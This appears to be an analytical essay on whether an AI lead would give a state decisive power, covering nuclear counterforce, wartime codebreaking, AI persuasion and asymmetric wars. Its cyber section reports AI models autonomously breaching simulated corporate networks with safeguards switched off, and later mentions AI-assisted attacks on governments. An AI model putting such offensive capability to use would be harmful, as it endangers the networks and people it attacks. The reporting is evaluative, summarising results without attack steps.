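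The country with the best AI may start with the weaker industry. China leads in industrial robots and makes most of the world's small commercial drones, along with many of their motors and batteries. Suppose China could build nine times as many drones a year as the United States, and robot factories let each country double its capacity every year, but the United States started doubling three years earlier. American capacity would grow eightfold before China's began to grow, which would still leave it slightly behind. It would stay behind unless it could double faster.

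A lead of that length could give the United States a large advantage in production only if it already had a comparable industrial base, could use its allies' factories, or could stop China from automating its own. With a lead of only a few months, it would have to fight mostly with the ships, aircraft and missiles it already had. Better software might make those much more effective, but it could not replace missiles that had been fired.

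## Could AI overcome an opponent's nuclear deterrent?

The Gulf War is a poor guide to what a technological lead would achieve against a nuclear-armed country. Such a country could lose its army and still destroy the attacker's cities if it has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage.

Monteiro thought even North Korea could hope to deter an invasion, and the political scientist James Fearon uses the same example in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have conquered a state of North Korea's size, with 7 per cent of the American population, unless another great power protected it. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, told 80,000 Hours that the United States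 and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but still can't make it give way on matters it cares about.

Fearon thinks nuclear weapons turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less, into auctions. In a nuclear crisis, each side "bids" by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a much weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

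A secure deterrent therefore limits what the leading state can do with a power gap, however large. The leading state can still apply sanctions or compete for marginal territory, but it can't safely threaten the other state's survival. AI could remove this limit if it let the leading state destroy the opponent's weapons, prevent their launch or intercept them in flight.

### Current arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives these estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

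| Country | Usable warheads | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| China | 620 | about 34 |

New START, the last treaty that made the United States and Russia exchange such figures, expired in February 2026.

China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles. In a surprise attack, an enemy would therefore have fewer separate targets to hit than the number of warheads suggests, although missing a single storage site could leave dozens of warheads intact. China is expanding its arsenal quickly. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has now, according to Defence Industry Europe.

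### How reliable would an attack have to be?

Suppose a country has 300 warheads on separate launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, three survive (300 × 0.01). The chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
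| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

This assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. If the same 300 warheads were on ten submarines, and the attacker could sink each submarine with 99 per cent probability, the average number of surviving warheads would still be three. But the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, and in the remaining cases at least 30 warheads would survive. Spreading warheads over many launchers makes it much less likely that an attacker could destroy them all.

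*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be to justify a first strike:

smallest worthwhile prize = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

Here *π* is the probability of complete success, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the cost of preparing the attack. If *I* is small, the prize must be worth 19 times the damage when the chance of success is 5 per cent, but only about a third of the damage when it is 74 per cent. The formula treats every failure as equally bad, whether three warheads survive or 200.

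An attacker would also have to know *π*, and Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate it reliably. The attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse against the real target. If there were a one in ten chance that some unknown decoy would fool the whole system, the attack would have at most a 90 per cent chance of success, however well the sensors had performed in simulations.

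### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, which they hide under netting, in tunnels or beneath bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding these trucks. American satellites and listening posts probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides images for training a recognition system.

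Even after an attacker finds a truck, the truck can move before a missile arrives. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could travel 20 kilometres in any direction during an intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight, so the attacker would have to cover a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the missile arrived in ten minutes, the circle would be only about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both areas, and a missile that received new directions in flight could reduce them further. If the truck doubled its speed, each area would be four times as large.

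Driving launchers faster is one of the cheap countermeasures that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe. A country could also cover more roads with netting, build dummy launchers or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

Small autonomous weapons might shorten the time between finding a launcher and hitting it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that such weapons could knock out nuclear forces and command posts especially quickly. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, reducing the fleet from about 67 to 60. But those bombers were parked at bases, and Russia later dispersed many of the rest.

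### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks. They can stay submerged for months, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and the ocean is noisy. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Each American submarine on duty carries roughly 80 to 100 warheads by Kristensen and Korda's figures, so missing even one would be disastrous for an attacker.

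AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes using a large number of radar satellites to detect the wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers to search the top 200 metres of the ocean. Because both methods give only occasional sightings, underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine.

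The lasers need clear weather, and clouds cover most of the ocean at any time. Most underwater drones have limited endurance and can communicate secretly only over a limited range, and many would have to operate near the opponent's coast, where its navy could sabotage them. The opponent could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy vessels could not follow.

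For parts of the 1960s to 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says the advantage was never enough for a disarming strike, and the Soviet Union also had missiles on land. The episode shows that a deterrent can weaken for years while its owner is slow to respond.

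### Disabling command systems

An attacker might instead stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. AI could help by finding flaws in the software that detects attacks and transmits orders. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems, though also the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to take over warning systems outright but might confuse or delay them.

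The American nuclear command system has more than 150 separate parts, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Attackers can't test malicious software on the real network without risking discovery. The damage might last only hours, so they would have to destroy the weapons before the system recovered. The opponent could also disconnect critical computers from outside networks and use printed codes for its orders.

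The opponent could also arrange to retaliate without orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if a nuclear attack seems to have destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

The defender could also launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. This policy, called launch on warning, mainly protects missiles in fixed silos, whose locations the attacker knows. The US Defense Department says that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and that a command centre gets the alert within three to four minutes. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves about 26 minutes to decide and launch. Pimpale points out that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path and hit a target 2,000 kilometres away in ten minutes,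 which would leave about six.

### Intercepting missiles

If a first strike destroys most of the opponent's weapons, missile defence only has to stop the rest. If the strike destroys 99 per cent of warheads and interceptors stop 90 per cent of those left, each original warhead has a one in a thousand chance of getting through. The figures below assume that each country has dispersed its whole stockpile on separate launchers, which favours the defender.

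| Country | Warheads | Chance none gets through, strike only | Strike and interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 60 | 55% | 94% |
| China | 620 | 0.2% | 54% |
| Russia | 4,400 | Practically zero | 1% |

The limit on a leader's power is thus least secure where the opponent's arsenal is smallest. Fearon's example of North Korea is persuasive today, but North Korea would probably be among the first states to lose a reliable deterrent if the technology for attacking nuclear arsenals improved.

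A 90 per cent interception rate is a generous assumption. A defence system has less than 30 minutes to track warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and distinguish them from decoys. Winter-Levy reports that an American system under discussion might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still be unable to stop an attack as large as Russia could mount. AI could better predict flight paths and recognise decoys, but the opponent can disguise its missile tests to mislead systems trained on data from them.

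Pimpale argues that the main obstacle to missile defence is cost, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leader. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Defence becomes worthwhile if the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, which is a hundredfold drop. But a tenfold drop would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the opponent could still add cheap decoys.

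Even a tenfold fall in the cost of rockets would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration. If AI made both free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so rockets would be only two to three times cheaper. To reach his tenfold figure, production costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. He expects AI to make many components much cheaper, which is plausible for parts whose price mostly reflects design and testing, but less so for metal, fuel and assembly.

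The opponent could also choose weapons the defence was not designed to stop. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and in October 2025 it tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile that it claimed had flown 14,000 kilometres. Fearon adds that a desperate country might smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory in advance. This would be a very dangerous way to restore deterrence, because the weapons could be discovered or stolen.

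### The dispute over counterforce

Attacks on an opponent's nuclear weapons are called counterforce. Even before the present AI boom, some scholars thought such attacks were becoming more effective. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is undermining countries' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. According to a summary from King's College London, more accurate weapons have weakened the protection of hardened silos, and better sensors have made concealment harder.

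Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for this conclusion about American missile submarines. The objection is important, but it does not settle whether countries with fewer or noisier submarines are safe.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and again in their 80,000 Hours interview, that deterrence is likely to survive AI. They accept that AI may make weapons easier to find, but doubt that it can give a leader enough confidence to attack submarines, trucks and silos all at once, since the opponent will respond to each improvement.

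Lieber and Press and Winter-Levy and Lalwani could all be right, because they use different benchmarks. Lieber and Press compare a disarming strike's chances of success today with those in the past, while Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare its future chances with near-certainty. Being able to destroy 90 per cent of an opponent's weapons instead of 50 per cent would be a huge improvement for an attacker, but it would still leave Russia with about 180 of its deployed warheads.

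It is harder to say how much partial success matters. Most academic theorists think it matters little, because a few dozen surviving warheads would still cause unacceptable damage. But American governments have long pursued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence institute NIDS, reports that some scholars at the optimistic end of the debate think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. The attacker's willingness to take risks could therefore matter as much as its technology.

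### How quickly could the opponent respond?

Most of the replies above work only if the opponent has time to adopt them. Satellite constellations and missile defences take years to build, and other countries can watch the work. But if AI suddenly became better at interpreting data that a government already collected, other countries might not know. This could expose mobile missiles before their owner realised it needed more decoys.

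New nuclear forces also take a long time to build. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its tests. A country can deploy netting and dummy trucks much faster, and it could use its own AI to design better deceptions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" for this reason.

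Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that very rapid AI progress is the best reason to doubt that deterrence will survive. Even then, a president would have to trust an AI system to have found every Chinese weapon, and order a nuclear attack on that basis. A leader who had used AI successfully for years might trust it more readily than one who had received it a month earlier, so a short lead might end before anyone was willing to act on it.

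### Losing the deterrent and fearing its loss

If one country could disarm another, its usable advantage would grow enormously, even with no change in economic output. It could threaten the other country's survival and expect obedience on matters that nuclear weapons now protect. This would be the strongest support for the claim that AI could create an unprecedented power gap. But a country that could disarm only China would still face Russia's 4,400 warheads, so it would not have a decisive strategic advantage over everyone. It might also choose not to use its advantage, as the United States did in 1945–49.

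If countries feared losing their deterrents but still had them, those deterrents would still limit the power gap. The leader might be richer than any earlier power, but it could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fear might even narrow the gap in nuclear forces by prompting weaker states to build more warheads. But the leader could also gain some extra influence if a rival made concessions because it wrongly believed it was defenceless.

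Fear would also make accidents more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A government that expected to lose contact with its forces might let lower-ranking officers or a machine decide whether to launch weapons.

Kristensen and Korda say that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, though observers assume that it mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring. Shorter warning times would increase the pressure to use it for decisions too, and an officer with six minutes to decide would have little time to check its analysis for errors. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

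## What would AI superiority in intelligence and cyber operations add?

A country that used AI to find an opponent's missile launchers would probably learn much else about the opponent. Intelligence superiority means knowing more about a rival than the rival knows in return, and acting on that knowledge sooner. A government that reads its rival's messages gains little if the rival is also reading its own, or if the translations arrive too late to use.

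Cyber operations, which break into computer networks, are a form of intelligence when they copy information. They can also disrupt whatever the network controls.

### What did Allied codebreaking achieve?

During the Second World War the Allies read many of the enemy's most important ciphers and gave the resulting intelligence the code name Ultra. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) traces its effect campaign by campaign. Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

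German submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941. Bletchley then broke the German naval cipher, which let convoys steer around the submarines, and sinkings fell to 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships. In the Mediterranean, decrypts showed when supply ships were sailing to General Rommel's army in North Africa, and the share sunk rose from 20 to 50 per cent in late 1941. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies located the 58 German divisions in the west with only two errors that affected the fighting.

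Hinsley rejects the claim that Ultra won the war, because Britain and the Soviet Union survived the most dangerous period with little or no help from it. But he thinks that without it the invasion of France might have had to wait until 1946. According to a British Academy memoir, he believed Ultra had shortened the war by at least one year and perhaps two, and some historians have suggested four. Such claims are overstated according to an official history of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as reported in The National's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to Britain’s Second World War effort ‘overstated’*. All these estimates rely on guesses about how the war would have gone without Ultra. For instance, if Germany had still been fighting in August 1945, the United States could have used atomic bombs against it. Hinsley mentions this possibility but leaves it open.

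### Why did it not replace armies?

In May 1941 the defenders of Crete knew the full German plan of attack in good time. They lost the island anyway, though the Germans suffered heavy losses. At El Alamein in 1942 the British had a continuous stream of decrypts, but Hinsley gives more of the credit to their 5 to 1 superiority in tanks and in the air. By March 1943 there were so many submarines in the Atlantic that convoys could no longer avoid them, however good the information. The Allies had to fight them with stronger escorts, aircraft and better radar, all of which Ultra made more effective.

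Access to the ciphers also came and went. Bletchley lost access to the German army's cipher in December 1941. German submarines returned to the North Atlantic in the autumn of 1942 with a new cipher, and Allied losses rose steeply until Bletchley broke it that December. For the first half of 1942, the Germans were themselves reading the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which helped Rommel.

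Slow decryption was another problem. For much of the battle of Gazala, in May and June 1942, Bletchley needed at least a week to decrypt the German army's messages. The average delay then fell to a day, and British commanders in the Middle East began to receive more timely intelligence than any other force had in a land campaign during the war. They still lost the port of Tobruk in June, because they took time to learn how to use the intelligence.

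### What could AI add?

An intelligence agency that collects more than its staff can read has to choose a sample. Suppose analysts read 1 per cent of intercepted messages, and a plan becomes clear only to someone who has seen two particular messages. The chance that they read both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. An AI system that reads every intercepted message will see both, though it still has to connect them. But it can't read messages that nobody has intercepted. Until the end of 1943, Ultra revealed little about German strength in France because the forces there communicated by land-line.

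AI could also translate and assess a message within minutes, removing much of the delay that hampered the British at Gazala. Governments publish very little about how well AI does this work, so any estimate of the gain is a guess.

AI might also help to break ciphers. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, called for an immediate upgrade of encryption after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA called the companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". But a joint statement by the NSA and two other bodies said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to encryption.

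The NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A country that broke a common cipher could therefore read years of messages it had collected from its rivals, even if they had since switched to a stronger cipher. Old messages would reveal a lot about how a government works, but less about what it will do next.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into a well-protected network has usually required scarce experts, so AI might let a state do it on a much larger scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

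The best public measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and that two later models exceeded that trend.

AISI also builds imitation company networks and has an AI model pursue a goal inside one on its own. The first two networks below were small and undefended. The third, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), had much stronger security and no planted way in.

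| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and leave out one run that an unrelated fault cut short. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

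These results don't show that AI can break into every organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, an error in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

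Three months earlier, OpenAI had reached a similar judgement in *Path to Astra* (2026), which designated GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI was applying its own standard to its own product, but AISI's results make the designation more credible.

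Attackers using AI have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI, and the count doesn't show what the attackers gained.

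### Persuasion

AI might also change what people in other countries believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them helped choose the topics and prepared in advance.

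| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

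AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When its replies were limited to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Most of AI's effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. The participants were paid volunteers, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. If a foreign government got 1 per cent of a population to have one such conversation, average opinion in the country would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 some months later.

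Chatbots that people use every day could have more influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power might go to AI suppliers, who can decide which positions their models promote. A country whose companies supplied most of the world's chatbots might gain influence this way, but mainly in countries that let them in. China does not give its public open access to the main American chatbots, so this kind of influence would probably be weakest over America's most important rival.

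### From test results to state power

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. When AISI tried several leading models on its own systems, every one found weaknesses worth fixing. The British government is also testing such models in its cyber defence, according to its *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Defenders can inspect and repair their own systems, but an attacker may need only one flaw that they missed. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alarm system didn't flag any of the AI's activity.

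Even a short lead could matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, though OpenAI released them only months apart. A country with models six months behind might be unable to find flaws that its rival was already exploiting. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, but cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the latest jumps. Rival countries use much of the same software, so a leader that kept a flaw secret to exploit it would also leave its own networks exposed.

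Breaking into many networks at once makes discovery more likely. Suppose a state is inside 100 networks, and each has a 1 per cent chance per month of detecting the intrusion. Any one intrusion has an 89 per cent chance of remaining undetected for a year, but the chance that all 100 remain undetected for even one month is only 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). The victim may also learn from a single discovery what to look for everywhere else.

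Intentions are harder to discover than capabilities. Ultra gave a month's notice that Rommel would attack at Gazala but revealed nothing about his plan. Later in the war the Allies often did learn German intentions, because they could read messages between Berlin and its senior commanders. AI could make such access more common, but it can't intercept a decision that a leader hasn't yet made. A government that expects its rival's AI to read all its messages can also send false ones. Before Normandy, the Allies used fake radio traffic to convince the Germans that an invented army was waiting in south-east England.

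Even an accurate warning system is easy to misuse. Suppose an AI system detects 99 per cent of preparations for a surprise attack and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of other weeks. If one week in 1,000 contains such preparations, 100,000 weeks would produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. Leaders might learn to ignore the system, or respond to a false alarm with an attack of their own.

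They can also reject good information because it contradicts what they believe. Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of the German invasion in 1941. Hinsley thinks the Allies might have avoided defeat at Arnhem in 1944 and the setback in the Ardennes that winter if they had considered Ultra more carefully. An AI adviser might argue its case better than a junior officer, but persuasive advice can also be wrong.

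### Is this a power gap in its own right?

Intelligence mostly multiplies other kinds of strength. If it doubles what an air force can do, a country with 100 aircraft gains the equivalent of 100 more, while a country with ten gains only ten. The closest thing to an exception in Hinsley's account is the Atlantic in 1941, when intelligence alone saved hundreds of ships by letting convoys avoid a fight.

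An intelligence lead is also difficult to use as a threat. A government can parade its missiles, but if it reveals that it is inside a rival's networks, the rival will try to shut it out. Britain kept Ultra, its intelligence from wartime codebreaking, secret until the 1970s. A secret advantage can help win a war, but it can't persuade a rival to back down beforehand, because the rival doesn't know about it.

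Cyber attacks are closer to an independent source of power, because they could shut down electricity or payments without an army. But engineers can often restore such systems, and a country with strong armed forces could retaliate militarily. The attacker would gain most if it had forces ready to exploit the confusion. Even if AI located all of a rival's nuclear weapons or disabled the system that commands them, the attacker would still need missiles to destroy the weapons.

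The leader in AI might not have the advantage, because a country with weaker models may have better spies. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

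## Would AI change why strong states lose small wars?

Strong states have lost many wars against much weaker opponents. Two common explanations are that they could not tell who the enemy was and that their voters tired of casualties. An AI lead might ease both problems, but it would change the results only if they were the main causes of defeat.

### How often does the weaker side win?

The best-known figures come from political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He multiplies each side's population by its number of troops, then halves the stronger side's result because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He calls a war asymmetric if the stronger side's result is still at least five times the weaker side's. He leaves out conflicts that kill fewer than about 1,000 people a year in battle.

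The threshold is lower than it sounds, because a state meets it with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many troops as its opponent, a lead of 10 to 1 before the halving. The formula also leaves out wealth and technology, so an AI lead would not affect the ratio.

Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title gives these results:

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the weaker side | Share |
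|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

These figures overstate how often the weaker side won, because the 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. If five of the last 22 such defeats were stalemates, the weaker side's share of real victories would fall to 40 per cent. The article also omits some easy victories for the stronger side, such as those of the United States in Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, because too few people died. The trend is probably too steep for these problems to explain away, but a superpower's chance of failure each time it uses force is likely to be well below 51 per cent.

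Governments have also become less successful against insurgents, armed groups that usually hide among civilians and avoid open battle. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments and occupiers won roughly 80 per cent of those that began before the end of the First World War but only about 40 per cent of later ones. A settlement that gave the insurgents part of what they wanted did not count as a win.

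A more lenient standard gives a smaller decline. Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, judge foreign powers only by whether they achieved military success against insurgents. In their 66 cases, the success rate fell from 72 per cent before 1946 to 48 per cent afterwards. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, find that governments still tend to win civil wars against guerrillas, while rebels do better in conventional wars. Guerrilla warfare therefore doesn't guarantee that rebels will win, though a foreign army, unlike most governments, can withdraw.

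### Five explanations

In 1975 Andrew Mack argued that strong states lose because they have less at stake. The weaker side is fighting for survival, while the stronger side's voters or rival politicians eventually ask why the war continues. Arreguín-Toft objects that governments can persuade themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did when it fought in South Africa to protect the sea route to India. He adds that unequal stakes can't explain why the weak win more often than they used to, since the stakes were unequal in the nineteenth century too.

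His own explanation is that the two sides use mismatched strategies. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one attacks its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he calls "barbarism", the systematic violation of the laws of war, which includes murdering civilians and putting them in concentration camps. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time when they used different kinds.

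This explains individual wars better than it explains the trend. Mismatched wars rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in 1800–49 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–98. At his average success rates, that change would have raised the weaker side's share of victories from 26 to 33 per cent. The actual share rose from 12 to 51 per cent, so something else must also have made strong states lose more often.

Lyall and Wilson think strong states began losing more small wars because their armies adopted motor vehicles. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched on foot and got much of their food locally, so they had to deal with the people around them. Modern soldiers live on bases and drive, so they learn less about who supports the insurgents and are more likely to punish the wrong people. As a test, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04 and found that the one with fewer vehicles did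 better. But the divisions had different commanders and served in different regions. In the wider data, the effect of vehicles is hard to isolate because armies acquired them in the same decades that nationalism spread and insurgents got automatic rifles and foreign sponsors.

Gil Merom argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that public opposition to brutality causes these defeats. France had badly weakened the rebel forces inside Algeria by 1960, but it left in 1962, after conscription and reports of torture had divided the French public. However, the Soviet Union had no free press, killed enormous numbers of Afghan civilians in the 1980s and still withdrew. Lyall later found that democracies did no worse against insurgents than other states.

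Patricia Sullivan argued in 2007 that whether a strong state wins depends on what it wants. Armies can seize territory or overthrow a government without anyone's consent, and force alone was enough for the Coalition to free Kuwait in 1991. But force is much less reliable when the aim is to make people change their behaviour or accept a new government.

### Vietnam

The United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its troops. Arreguín-Toft puts the lead at 53 to 1 after halving the American figure and adding allies.

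American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 did not stop its leaders from supporting the war in the South. American troops won most of the pitched battles, so the North put more of its effort into guerrilla warfare. Its regular units also learned to fight so close to American troops that the Americans could not safely use artillery or aircraft. The US Army relied heavily on shelling and air strikes to fight the guerrillas, which killed many civilians. The Marines placed small platoons in villages alongside local militia, but only a few thousand men served in these platoons.

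The United States also tried to get information from machines. From 1967 it dropped thousands of microphones and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North's supply route through Laos. Computers in Thailand used the signals to direct air strikes. The strikes destroyed many trucks, but in 1972 the North still had enough troops and tanks in place for a major offensive. Another programme, Phoenix, used informers to identify members of the communists' secret organisation in the villages. It did real damage, but officials had quotas to fill, and some people denounced their personal enemies.

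Vietnam fits several explanations. The North cared more about the outcome and changed its strategy, the Americans often could not identify the guerrillas, and the American aim of a stable non-communist South depended on the South Vietnamese. But the North conquered the South in 1975 with a conventional army, two years after American troops had left, and better information about guerrillas would not have stopped that army.

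### Afghanistan

The war in Afghanistan is a better test of what AI might change, because the United States already had armed drones and a large biometric database, and for years lost few soldiers. The war followed the pattern Sullivan would expect. The United States overthrew the Taliban government in about two months in 2001, with air power, Afghan allies and a few hundred Americans on the ground. It then spent nearly 20 years trying to build a government that could survive without American help.

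Almost 500 American soldiers died in Afghanistan in 2010, but about 10 to 25 a year died between 2015 and 2020, because Afghan troops had taken over most of the fighting. The low losses probably helped Washington stay longer but did not help it win, and the Taliban gained ground throughout those years.

In August 2021 the Afghan government collapsed within days as many of its soldiers surrendered or went home. The army and police had about 300,000 members on paper, but corrupt commanders had invented some of them to collect their pay. The government also fell because the Taliban had long had a refuge in Pakistan and because the departing Americans withdrew the contractors who maintained the Afghan air force. AI might have kept the aircraft flying and exposed the invented soldiers, but it is harder to see how it would have persuaded soldiers to risk their lives for a government that often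 failed to pay or feed them.

### Fewer casualties and smaller armies

If machines drove the convoys and searched the buildings, the stronger side would lose fewer people and could stay longer. Mack's explanation would then apply less, since voters have less reason to demand an end to a war when fewer of their own people are dying. Lower casualties might also tempt governments into wars in which they have even less at stake.

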